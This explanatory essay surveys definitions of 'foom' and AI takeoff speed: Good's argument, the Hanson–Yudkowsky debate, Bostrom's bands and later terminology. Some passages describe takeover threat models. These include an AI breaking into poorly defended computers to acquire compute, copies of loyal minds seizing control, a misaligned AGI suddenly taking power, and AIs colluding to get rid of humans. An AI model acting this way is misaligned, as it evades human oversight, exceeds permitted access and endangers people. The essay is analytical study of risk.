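# Foom and AI takeoff speed: definitions, measures and disputes

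## What the words mean and why no definition is standard

"Foom" is a nickname for an intelligence explosion, a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI helping to make better AI. People who study the possibility use "takeoff" for the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, and "takeoff speed" for how fast it happens. Foom has no precise definition. The word got its meaning in a 2008 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, now describes it as "more or less a synonym" of "hard takeoff", a quick and sudden transition to superintelligence.

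"Fast takeoff" has several conflicting definitions. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) listed Hanson's forecast under "slow" takeoff because Hanson denies that one project would get far ahead of the rest. Yet Hanson also argues that machine intelligence could make the economy double within months. Popular writing mostly ignores these differences. For example, the host's introduction to Naam's sceptical essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) treats "fast takeoff", "FOOM" and the technological Singularity as one expected event.

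### Good's argument and the premise it leaves out

The idea behind all these words goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Good's reasoning then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that people build one ultraintelligent machine.
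2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine is better at it than any human.
3. It can therefore design a machine better than any that humans could design, and so better than itself.
4. The new machine can do the same, and so can its successor.
5. An "intelligence explosion" follows and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good's famous paragraph goes almost straight from the third step to the fifth. Ord (2026) observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the paragraph only implies the repetition in the fourth step. In his abstract, though, Good does predict that ultraintelligent machines will design all later machines.

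A bigger gap is that the first four steps show only that improvement can continue, not that it will amount to much. An explosion also requires each improvement to make the next one at least as easy to reach, which Good does not state. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called this missing premise the "proportionality thesis": increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence doubles in about eight generations and passes a hundred times its starting level within fifty. In Chalmers's example of how the thesis could fail, a 10% gain yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good said it would, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting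 level.

Chalmers considered two other ways the premise could fail. Intelligence might have a ceiling, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. He also pointed out that the premise need not hold forever or for every kind of machine, since a hundred sufficiently large steps within one family of AI systems might be enough for superintelligence. This makes Good's argument easier to defend, but reasoning about the word "intelligence" cannot establish whether real AI research would produce those steps.

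The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers noted that if it works on one scale of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version of that scale. For example, successive machines that score 2, 4, 8 and 16 on one scale score 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a logarithmic version of it, so what looked like an explosion becomes steady progress. Chalmers therefore admitted only scales that agree well enough with intuitive judgements of intelligence. No scale of that kind that extends far past human level is generally accepted, so writers who want to define a takeoff have used other measures, such as calendar time, world output or the share of human work that AI can do. These measures do not change together.

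Good's argument also doesn't specify how long a machine takes to design its successor. Chalmers added the words "soon after", arguing that such systems would run on much faster hardware than the brain. He defined "soon" as "within decades", but acknowledged that some people would say days.

### Constant and shrinking doubling times

Doubling times make much of the later argument about speed easier to follow. A quantity grows exponentially if its doubling time stays constant, and faster than exponentially if each doubling takes less time than the one before. Most people who speak of an explosion have the faster pattern in mind.

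In an example Chalmers quotes from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky, computing speed doubles with every two years of research work. Once AI systems of human ability do that research, the first doubling takes two calendar years. The systems then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months.

| Doublings completed | Speed (start = 1) | Years elapsed if every doubling takes two years | Years elapsed if each doubling takes half as long as the last |
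|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 3.875 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | just under 4 |

The last column never reaches four years, no matter how many rows are added. As Chalmers says, physical limits would stop any real process first, although those limits might be far above human ability. If doubling times shrink more slowly, the doublings need not all happen before a fixed date.

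Acceleration and speed are different. A quantity that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year without accelerating beyond exponential growth. If a quantity's doubling time falls from 24 years to 12, its growth is accelerating, but it is still growing too slowly for anyone to call it foom.

### Four questions in one word

In the 2008 debate, "foom" meant a takeoff that was fast, sudden, confined to one place and driven by an AI improving itself. One word was enough until people began to accept some parts of this description and reject others.

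The length of a takeoff depends on which events mark its start and end. The Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* put Yudkowsky's estimate at anywhere from a few hours to a few years, "depending on what point you measured from". People usually measure from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work humans do, to superintelligence. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting at Planned Obsolescence, finds both terms imprecise. Cotra suspects that people who expect AGI within a year or two are often forecasting a mild version of it. This earlier starting point would make their takeoff look longer, even if they expect superintelligence in the same year as everyone else.

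Progress is said to jump when it departs from its trend. Barnett defined a continuous takeoff as one roughly in line with what people would have expected by extrapolating past progress. Such a takeoff can still be very fast. Astral Codex Ten compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but skiing down is still dangerous. Barnett conceded that anyone extrapolating from the eighteenth century would have missed the industrial revolution, so whether a takeoff counts as continuous depends on which past one extrapolates. The philosopher David Thorstad includes discontinuity in the meaning of "singularity", but Thorstad means a discontinuity in human history, which smooth growth in AI capability could also produce.

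Locality concerns whether the gains stay inside one project or spread across many firms and countries. This contrast also has several names. Barnett treats "individual" against "collective" takeoff as roughly the same contrast as local against global, with "unipolar" and "multipolar" close in meaning. A faster takeoff leaves less time for advances to spread, but they can still spread widely, as in Hanson's forecast of a fast takeoff.

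Self-improvement is a claim about causes, and a person can accept or reject it independently of the other three. According to AISafety.info, Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary improvement of AI by human researchers may produce big enough leaps before self-improvement matters. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher associated with "slow takeoff", considers an intelligence explosion very likely, so using the term to mean "no intelligence explosion" misrepresents his view.

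### Capabilities and their effects

Even a clearly defined question about how long takeoff lasts can have two answers, because AI may become able to do something long before the world changes as a result. Tom Davidson modelled the transition in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), and the longer *Takeoff speeds report* behind it distinguishes two speeds. Capabilities takeoff speed is how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human intelligence. Impact takeoff speed is how quickly AI's effect on the world grows from significant to transformative, meaning comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. For the economy, Davidson suggested about $5 trillion a year of added output as "significant" and a roughly tenfold rise in the growth rate as an example of "transformative".

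Either capabilities or effects can take off faster. Capabilities can take off quickly and effects slowly if regulation and safety concerns hold back AI's use and those obstacles ease over decades. The reverse happens when businesses adopt more advanced systems with less delay than earlier ones. In Davidson's extreme case, rules prevent almost all of AI's economic effects until a misaligned AGI suddenly seizes power, so economic growth data would show almost no sign of AI's progress beforehand.

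Limits on physical equipment can also make AI's effects grow more slowly than its capabilities. A house still needs materials, however much thinking goes into it. In Davidson's model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if machines, buildings and technology stay as they are. He thought the speed of effects was probably more important than the speed of capabilities, and harder to forecast because more things influence it.

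Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by its effects on physical technology. If AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics in 2028, her measure would be how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On the classic fast view, the physical world changes very little for some months while software improves itself, and then centuries' worth of technology arrives within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop strengthens only as AI also automates the physical side of its own production, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff at all, and think automated science would only make research modestly faster or keep it from stagnating.

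This distinction can change AGI forecasts by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted, separate capability, deployment and societal transformation. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires deployment, was 2116. Those dates are old, but the 69-year gap comes from changing the question within one survey. Better definitions would not end the dispute, because Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often disagree about timelines and risk even when they use the same definitions.

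### How people have used the terms

Barnett compiled his list of about a dozen entries because he kept finding that people who argued for "slow" or "fast" takeoff meant something quite different from what he had supposed. Some entries differed in how they measured takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used calendar time, Christiano used world output, and the researcher Tobias Baumann used the share of economic activity due to autonomous AI. Baumann also allowed takeoff to be measured in "economic time" or "political time", which adjust for how fast the economy or society is already changing. Barnett could say only that one entry, "semihard takeoff", lay somewhere between soft and hard.

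Six years later, the economist Tom Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collected definitions from 28 works published between 1965 and 2026. He found that "most terms are coined once and never reused." A handful became shared vocabulary, including "intelligence explosion", "singularity", "recursive self-improvement" and "explosive growth". "Foom" does not appear in the survey, although two of the works in it are Yudkowsky's. The survey is one researcher's selection and leans towards economics, so it is better evidence about written definitions than about how people talk.

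The quotations that Cunningham gathered also show that a shared word need not carry a shared meaning:

- For the novelist Vernor Vinge in 1993, the Singularity was a point where "our old models must be discarded".
- For the economist William Nordhaus in 2021, it was the time when economic growth crosses 20% a year.
- For Philippe Aghion and two co-authors in 2019, singularities featured unbounded machine intelligence or economic growth in finite time.

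A world economy growing at 21% a year would have passed Nordhaus's threshold but not the one in Aghion's paper, which is infinite. "Explosive growth" also has more than one meaning. Davidson used it in 2021 for growth in world output above 30% a year, and in 2026, with co-authors, for growth faster than exponential, whatever its rate.

Cunningham found "recursive self-improvement" so troublesome that he stopped using it as a technical term. In a July 2026 note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, he and his colleague Parker Whitfill described three uses. Some people apply the term to any feedback in which AI helps to make better AI. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that develops its successor with no humans involved. By the loosest use, recursive self-improvement is already happening, since AI writes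 much of the code at AI companies. Anthropic was following the strictest use when it wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". Ord keeps the term and applies it very broadly, even to gains that soon fizzle out. Cunningham and Whitfill instead ask whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour or computing. The terminology was still under discussion in November 2026, when Mowshowitz (2026) covered another post about it in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

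The older term, "intelligence explosion", has no settled definition either. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) defines it as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances "into months or less". The co-authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper treats self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven explosion and includes a calculation in which each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the last, but it gives no threshold at which an explosion would have begun. One of its proposals is that governments consider requiring AI companies to report data for detecting the onset of an intelligence explosion. Chan, Winter and colleagues write in a note on the word "onset" that defining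 the event precisely enough to measure "is tricky and remains an area for future work".

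## The 2008 debate in which "foom" got its meaning

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the future of AI on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared, in June 2008 and again, at much greater length, that November and December. Their posts fill most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which also includes the transcript of a live debate from 2011. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky was a research fellow, published the book.

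Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. Hanson thought they disagreed most about the chance that a single AI written by programmers would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put this chance below 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

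### Two forecasts of very fast change

Hanson expected the change to begin with emulations of human brains, or "ems". An em is software that copies a particular person's brain closely enough to think and work as that person would. He imagined dozens of groups trying to build the first em once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The winner would probably be no more than a year ahead of its nearest rival. It would then need many small improvements to bring the cost of an em below human wages, and knowledge of those improvements would leak. Once ems were cheap, their owners could copy ems of skilled workers like any other software, and ems would soon dominate the economy.

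Hanson thought that the world economy might grow a hundred to a thousand times faster after a transition of several years. If output doubled every sixteen years before the transition, as Yudkowsky assumed when he described Hanson's view, it would double every six days to two months afterward. In an article from earlier in 2008, Hanson wrote of a doubling time between a week and a month.

Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an AI directly, and thought they might spend years on it before it could improve itself in a sustained way. He thought it would reach this point by the time it could write its own textbooks on AI theory, and probably well before. It would then redesign itself, invent molecular manufacturing and stop needing the human economy.

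Yudkowsky gave no firm duration. Hanson summarised his forecast as roughly a week, and Yudkowsky answered that his core argument would still hold if the process took two years. He pointed out that a processor running at two billion cycles a second completes about 10^15 steps in a week, so a week is not a short time for a computer. This is a good reason to distrust human intuitions about how much can happen in a week, but it does not show how many steps an AI would need to redesign itself.

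| | Hanson | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| What comes first | Emulations of human brains | An AI that programmers write directly |
| Start of the fast phase | An em costs less than human wages | The AI can keep improving itself |
| Pace | World output doubles in weeks, after a transition of several years | One AI becomes vastly more capable in weeks, or at most a few years |
| Mechanism | Cheap copies of skilled workers, plus many small innovations | The AI rewrites its own design and acquires more computing power |
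| Who gains | Owners of ems and other capital, in many firms and countries | Whoever or whatever the AI's goals favour |

Both forecasts are extreme by ordinary standards. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's growth rate was much too high, but he called locality "the real sticking point". He could easily imagine the AI sector as a whole growing very quickly, but found it hard to imagine one project getting far ahead of the others.

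Whether a foom stays local also depends on how long it takes. When Yudkowsky allowed that a foom might take two years, Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could plausibly stay secret for two years. A slower foom can therefore stay local only if the project is well hidden or has a lead that nobody else can close.

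### Yudkowsky's argument from recursion

Yudkowsky began by distinguishing designers from their designs. Natural selection designed cats, which did not redesign it in turn. Human brains produced science and industry, but nobody has redesigned the brain. The minds behind technology have therefore stayed much the same even as technology has sped up. An AI that could rewrite itself would improve the designer as well as the designs.

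He also expected progress to come in jumps. One cause is a cascade, in which each improvement opens the way to another, as farming led to surpluses, cities and writing. Another is insight, a piece of knowledge that, like calculus, makes many problems easier to solve. The most important cause is recursion, in which improvements increase the ability to make further improvements.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that recursion alone is not enough. He gave the example of an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. It might make itself 20% faster and use the time saved to look for more improvements. If each round of gains is a fifth as large as the last, the total rises from 20% to 24% and then to 24.8%, but never passes 25%. His best working example of recursive self-improvement was Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s. It could rewrite its own problem-solving rules,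 including the rules for changing rules. It became champion at a war game called Traveller, but then it too ran out of useful improvements. Yudkowsky blamed its lack of insight, since it changed its rules either blindly or by simple procedures. An AI that understood AI theory might well do better.

Yudkowsky put the argument in mathematical terms in *Hard Takeoff* (2008). If a fixed designer adds the same amount of capability each year, capability grows linearly, y = mt. If the rate of improvement is instead proportional to capability, dy/dt = my, growth is exponential. Human knowledge seemed to grow about exponentially with unchanged brains, so Yudkowsky expected an even steeper curve once the designers improved too. He thought the process would either peter out or "go FOOM". A gentle takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he considered unlikely.

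This reasoning confuses the shape of a curve with its speed. Suppose dy/dt = my^a, where a is the strength of the feedback. If a is exactly 1, the doubling time stays constant. If a is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if it is above 1, each takes less time. Yudkowsky was right that exactly 1 is a narrow target, but growth can miss it and still be slow. With a = 1.1, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before, so if the first takes ten years, the first ten take about 75 years altogether. One reader of *Hard Takeoff* objected more simply that m can have any value, so the equation cannot separate fast growth from slow until somebody estimates m.

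Another reader, Phil, asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a slow takeoff while also saying that no mathematics would predict its course. Yudkowsky answered that the speeds humans find comfortable are a tiny part of the possible range, just as temperatures fit for life are rare in the universe, so an AI would probably be either much slower or much faster. Phil replied that humans would do all the early work and that the AI would still rely on them for a time, for example to make its parts. Phil seems to have the stronger argument about the early years. The process starts at a human pace, so the question is how quickly it exceeds that pace.

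More computing power could also speed an AI up. In an example from *Hard Takeoff*, an AI running on a thousand processors has fifty years of planned improvements ahead of it. It then rents a much larger cluster or breaks into poorly defended computers on the internet. Yudkowsky supposed that ten thousand times the computing power might make it improve itself only ten times as fast. That would still cut the fifty years to five, and any improvements along the way would shorten the time further. The example works even if returns to computing power are low, but it requires a vast supply of additional computers. A small project might find one, but a project already using a large share of the world's AI chips could not multiply its supply by ten thousand.

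Yudkowsky cited humans and chimpanzees as evidence that modest changes in design can bring huge gains. They share about 95% of their DNA, by his figure, and their brains have much the same anatomy, but only humans have built a civilisation. He called this only a light suggestion, because several million years leave time for many separate adaptations. Hanson instead credited language, which let humans accumulate knowledge across generations in a way chimpanzees could not copy. Culture of this kind brings little benefit until there is enough of it, so it could produce a sudden advance without any great improvement in the brain. Both accounts fit the same facts, so the comparison provides little evidence about how easily an AI could find a better design for itself.

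### Hanson's argument from the history of growth

Hanson wanted to rely on concepts that economists had already tested on other kinds of growth. He counted three sudden and lasting increases in the growth rate over the last few million years, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Dozens of other factors had become more or less important without having such an effect. In 2013, he concluded that the ability of AIs to change their own design was unlikely to cause a foom unless there was some special reason to expect it. He also noted that the gains had spread more equally with each transition, and he thought all three transitions had come mainly from better ways of sharing innovations.

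Three events are a small sample, and Hanson called them a "useful, if weak" guide. During the debate he put the probability that the next transition would break the pattern at between a quarter and a half. Yudkowsky preferred two other comparisons, the origin of life and the origin of human intelligence. In both cases the newcomer far surpassed everything else. The forecast depends largely on which list is used, and both lists are too short to justify relying on them. Hanson explained the difference by arguing that life and humans kept their advantages because non-living matter and other species could not copy them, while farmers and factory owners could copy one another. His explanation is more useful than either list because it turns the dispute into a question about how easily one AI project can copy another's advances.

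Yudkowsky also complained that Hanson's forecast of the next growth rate seemed to be the same whether the next great invention was a superintelligence or a series of drugs that each added five IQ points. Hanson replied that his estimate was an average over all possible causes. Averaging makes the estimate consistent, but less useful to anyone asking what self-improving AI in particular would do.

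Hanson's favourite example against a local foom was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that a team use computers to build better tools, then use those tools to build even better ones. In 1968 his team showed the public a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that powerful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky answered that a mouse helps with only part of the work and does not design better mice. He said the outcome might have been different if every click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. Engelbart's failure is good evidence about weak feedback, but much weaker evidence about an AI that can do most of the research itself.

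Hanson also distrusted arguments based only on two things that speed each other up. A real economy has many such feedback loops, and together they usually produce steady exponential growth. A foom would need a loop much stronger than all the factors that slow growth down. Economic growth theory does not rule out such a loop, but Hanson thought Yudkowsky had given no good reason to expect one.

### Whether one project could leave the rest behind

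By the end, the debate depended largely on whether an AI's ability comes mostly from its architecture, meaning the basic design of the mind, or from its content, meaning the large body of particular knowledge and skills inside it. If a few deep insights into architecture account for most of the ability, a single team might find them and get far ahead of everyone else. If ability comes mostly from content, a single team is unlikely to gather enough of it alone to do the same.

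Hanson imagined a project that finds twenty insights in a row, each of which doubles its system's effectiveness. Together they would make the system about a million times as effective, which Hanson considered nowhere near enough to take over the world. He had in mind an increase of more than twenty orders of magnitude, because he measured ability by something like economic output and started from a machine much less capable than one person. Yudkowsky thought that twenty orders of magnitude in a week sounded wrong. He estimated two to six between the point where self-improvement takes hold and the invention of molecular manufacturing, with more to follow. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, so Hanson's twenty insights would have matched Yudkowsky's highest estimate if the two men were measuring the same thing. They probably were not, and neither gave a way to convert one measure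 into the other.

Yudkowsky also argued that it would be hard for AIs to share what they had learned, because AIs with different designs would store their concepts in different forms. In 2008 AI developers could obtain data, but they rarely built on what another program had learned from it. Improvements would therefore tend to stay inside the AI that made them. This barrier proved lower than he expected, at least for neural networks. Developers now routinely build on models that others have released and train new models on the output of older ones. Hanson's picture of shared standards and leaking information fits this practice better.

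Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts, described how one project could dominate even in Hanson's world of ems. The leading project could scan a few loyal experts and make millions of copies, all with the same aims. The copies could buy up computers, work at high speed and restore earlier versions of themselves if their loyalties drifted. A government might do the same behind closed borders. Hanson doubted that copies would cooperate so well, since twins fight and ideological movements split. Shulman asked him how likely a secret government project with a six-month lead would be to take control. Hanson gave no figure and asked for a detailed model of how it would happen. Shulman's scenario is important because it requires no breakthrough in the design of minds.

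Whether a takeoff is local does not decide whether it is safe, because even if no AI outpaces the others, the AIs together may outpace humanity. Near the end of the debate, Yudkowsky argued that AIs might trade improvements that biological brains could not use, and that AIs without any concern for humans might agree to get rid of them. Hanson replied that AIs would need property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and that exterminating humans would threaten those institutions.

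The 2011 debate was held at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first to achieve an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming or industry had of theirs. Support for Yudkowsky's side fell from 45 votes to 32 and support for Hanson's from 40 to 33, as many in the audience became undecided. Having lost fewer votes, Hanson won by the usual rule for such debates, though he remarked that contrarians usually do.

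### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had measured how strong the feedback would be. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to state what would need measuring, which he called "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI, or the people running it, can use some of the AI's mental work to make it larger, faster or better designed, and the improved AI can then do more mental work. The returns are how much more it can do after each round of improvement.

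Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. The average number of neutrons in the next round for each neutron in this one is called k. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if k is below 1. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down 28 minutes later.

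About 0.6% of the reactor's neutrons came out late, from the decay of the fragments of split atoms. The reactor needed these late neutrons to push k above 1, and waiting for them slowed the whole reaction. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. A doubling at that k takes about 1,150 rounds in either case, so the difference between two minutes and a tenth of a second comes entirely from the length of a round. The speed of an AI takeoff likewise depends on the length of a round, called the generation time, as well as on k. An AI that improves itself by changing software might complete a round quickly, while one that needs new chip factories would have to wait years.

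Yudkowsky then described three possible cases for AI, as points on a spectrum:

- **Intelligence fizzle (k below 1).** Each further gain in performance takes exponentially more work. For example, if the return on an investment is its natural logarithm, 1,000 units of work bring back about 6.9. Reinvesting those 6.9 raises the return by less than 0.01.
- **Intelligence combustion (k slightly above 1).** AIs join a world economy that already reinvests its gains, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributed this view, roughly, to Hanson.
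- **Intelligence explosion (k well above 1, with short rounds).** An AI improves its own software or obtains more computers, without having to wait for new chip factories.

Yudkowsky used human evolution to argue against a fizzle. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so the returns to natural selection had not collapsed as brains approached the human level. But natural selection and AI research produce improvements in different ways, and the evidence stops at human intelligence, where the explosion is supposed to start.

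A common reason to expect a fizzle is that software can improve only so much. *Why AI may not foom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a program that is 25% efficient, which can double its efficiency only twice. Programmers also tend to get the largest gains first, from the choice of algorithm, and smaller ones from later adjustments. This is a strong objection to foom if AI systems are already close to the best possible design. Yudkowsky thought the human brain was far from optimal. He estimated that its signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light and that its basic operations use about a million times the minimum energy that physics allows. These figures suggest that hardware could improve a great deal, but they do not show how hard that would be or how much software could improve.

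The reactor analogy is also limited because mental work has no agreed unit that could be counted the way physicists count neutrons, so k for AI is only a metaphor. Yudkowsky acknowledged this and did not expect precise calculations. He proposed that each side formally write down the return curves it assumed, so that others could check which ones were inconsistent with the historical record. Economists have since estimated a narrower quantity, the returns to research effort in software.

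### The word since the debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky used "foom" loosely even in 2008. Hanson titled his post about a takeoff spread over the whole economy "Emulations Go Foom", and Yudkowsky wrote of life itself going "FOOM". Readers of *Hard Takeoff* later asked in the comments what the word meant and whether it was an acronym. None of the answers gave a threshold for what counted as foom. Some said it was a sound effect, or that it meant extremely rapid self-improvement. One said that an AI's abilities would follow something like an exponential curve until they shot past the human level, although Yudkowsky had introduced foom in that post as an alternative to steady exponential growth.

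Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, later separated three terms:

- **Rapid capability gain** means that AI goes from having little impact to having an astronomically large one, and does so quickly in absolute terms.
- **Hard takeoff** means a rapid capability gain that is also discontinuous.
- **Intelligence explosion** means a hard takeoff that comes from recursive self-improvement.

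Bensinger treated "foom" as a synonym for "intelligence explosion", though he noted that people also use it when an already capable AI jumps to a still higher level. Under his definitions, someone can expect a dangerous leap without expecting self-improvement to cause it. But he gave no number for "rapid", and his definition of an intelligence explosion is narrower than many others. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) would count a smooth acceleration that compressed years of AI progress into months as an intelligence explosion, but Bensinger would not.

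Yudkowsky no longer thinks that a dangerous leap requires self-improvement first, but he still predicts a foom. He is confident of it only for AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann. He says it might start lower, perhaps even with an AI that is in some ways less intelligent than a human. He has also conceded that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, advanced faster and earlier in the 2010s than his position in the debate with Hanson had suggested.

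Hanson remained unconvinced. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said it was too early to put much effort into the risks of AI, because people would understand the problem better later and he had heard no compelling reason to spend the resources sooner. That advice makes sense if problems develop slowly and visibly, but following it would be disastrous if Yudkowsky's original forecast were right.

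Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw how companies would build advanced AI. Astral Codex Ten considers Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008, because machine learning has progressed much faster than brain emulation. Yudkowsky suspected in 2008 that an ordinary desktop computer could run a mind roughly as formidable as a human's. That may still be possible, but companies have relied on enormous data centres. Hanson was more accurate in 2011, when he said that most successes in AI come when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. Neural networks were decades old by then. Yudkowsky was more accurate about generality. He doubted that an AI could match people at a job such as biology research unless it could also learn many other jobs, and today's leading systems are general in this way. These predictions concern how AI would reach human level, but the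 two men disagreed mainly about what would happen after that.

Astral Codex Ten names Paul Christiano, who does not expect ems to come first, as Hanson's successor in arguing for gradual change. When Yudkowsky debated Christiano in 2021, they argued about how fast world output would double before AI transformed the economy, a test that does not measure whether one project would pull ahead.

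## Bostrom's measure of the time from human level to superintelligence

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether a takeoff would last weeks or years without agreeing on when it starts or ends. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, specified both points. He defined the length of a takeoff as the calendar time the most advanced AI system takes to rise from one level of ability to another.

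The clock starts when the system roughly matches a representative adult who can use the information sources and technology of a developed country. It stops at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellectual ability of all humanity. Bostrom tied both levels to people as they were around 2014, so that later gains in human ability would not move them. He then sorted takeoffs into three bands:

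| Band | Duration | What people could do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try one approach after another, train experts, negotiate treaties and build new safeguards |
| Moderate | Months or years | Apply existing laws and security systems, with little time to study the problem or develop new ones |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | At most, carry out simple actions that somebody planned beforehand |

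Bostrom expected that in a slow takeoff, most early preparations would become obsolete as better solutions appeared. In a fast one, early preparations would decide the outcome, because "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." A moderate takeoff might stay secret, and the upheaval it caused could give small groups unusual influence.

Bostrom also used the bands to judge whether one project could outrun the rest. He inferred from past technology races that the leader is typically a few months to a few years ahead. If a takeoff lasts days, the leading project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects could take off at the same time without any getting far ahead. A moderate takeoff could have either outcome. Bostrom considered a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, although he admitted that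 neither has a historical precedent.

### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom based this forecast on a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that the developers, the outside world and the system itself put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of improvement takes. Bostrom wrote that the formula would remain "merely qualitative" until somebody specified how to measure its terms. The only method he gave for measuring recalcitrance was to compare the effort with the improvement it produced, which makes the formula true by definition. The formula cannot predict anything without an added assumption about how recalcitrance changes as the system improves.

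The simplest assumption is that recalcitrance is a constant, k. If the system supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence, I, then dI/dt = I/k. Intelligence then grows exponentially, doubling about every 0.69k. If k is one year, intelligence doubles about every eight months and grows a thousandfold in about seven years. If k is a century, the thousandfold increase takes about seven centuries.

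In Bostrom's other example, recalcitrance falls as the system improves. At first, a constant amount of outside effort, c, doubles the system's intelligence, I, every 18 months. Because the same effort keeps producing larger gains, recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I. Eventually the system contributes as much effort as everyone else combined, a point that Bostrom called the crossover. From then on, dI/dt = (c + I)I. The next doubling takes only 7.5 months, and under this equation intelligence becomes infinite 18 months after the crossover. Bostrom noted that physical limits would prevent this.

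Bostrom acknowledged that recalcitrance often rises, because people tend to make the easiest improvements first, but he did not work through an example. Benthall (2017) worked through one in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, showing that if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra difficulty eventually cancels out the extra effort, and growth is only linear.

The table below compares the three assumptions. In every column, the system is equally intelligent and equally hard to improve at the crossover, and outside effort stays constant afterwards.

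| Intelligence (crossover = 1) | Time if recalcitrance falls as 1/I | Time if recalcitrance stays constant | Time if recalcitrance rises in proportion to I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 months | 10.5 months | 15.4 months |
| 4 | 12.2 months | 2 years | 4.5 years |
| 16 | 16.4 months | 4.6 years | 28 years |
| 1,000 | just under 18 months | 13.5 years | about 2,150 years |

If recalcitrance stays constant, growth becomes almost exactly exponential once the system supplies most of the effort, and intelligence then doubles every 18 months. The three columns differ little at the first doubling but greatly by the tenth. A forecast from this formula therefore depends mostly on how recalcitrance changes far above human level, where nobody has any observations.

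### Why recalcitrance might be low

Bostrom thought recalcitrance might drop near human level because the system could suddenly use resources that were already available, which he called "overhangs". For example, a machine that learned to read with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but at a computer's speed, might master the whole Library of Congress within weeks. Its developers could also buy more computers to run it faster or to run many copies. If one key missing insight had been holding AI back, finding it might carry a system straight past human level.

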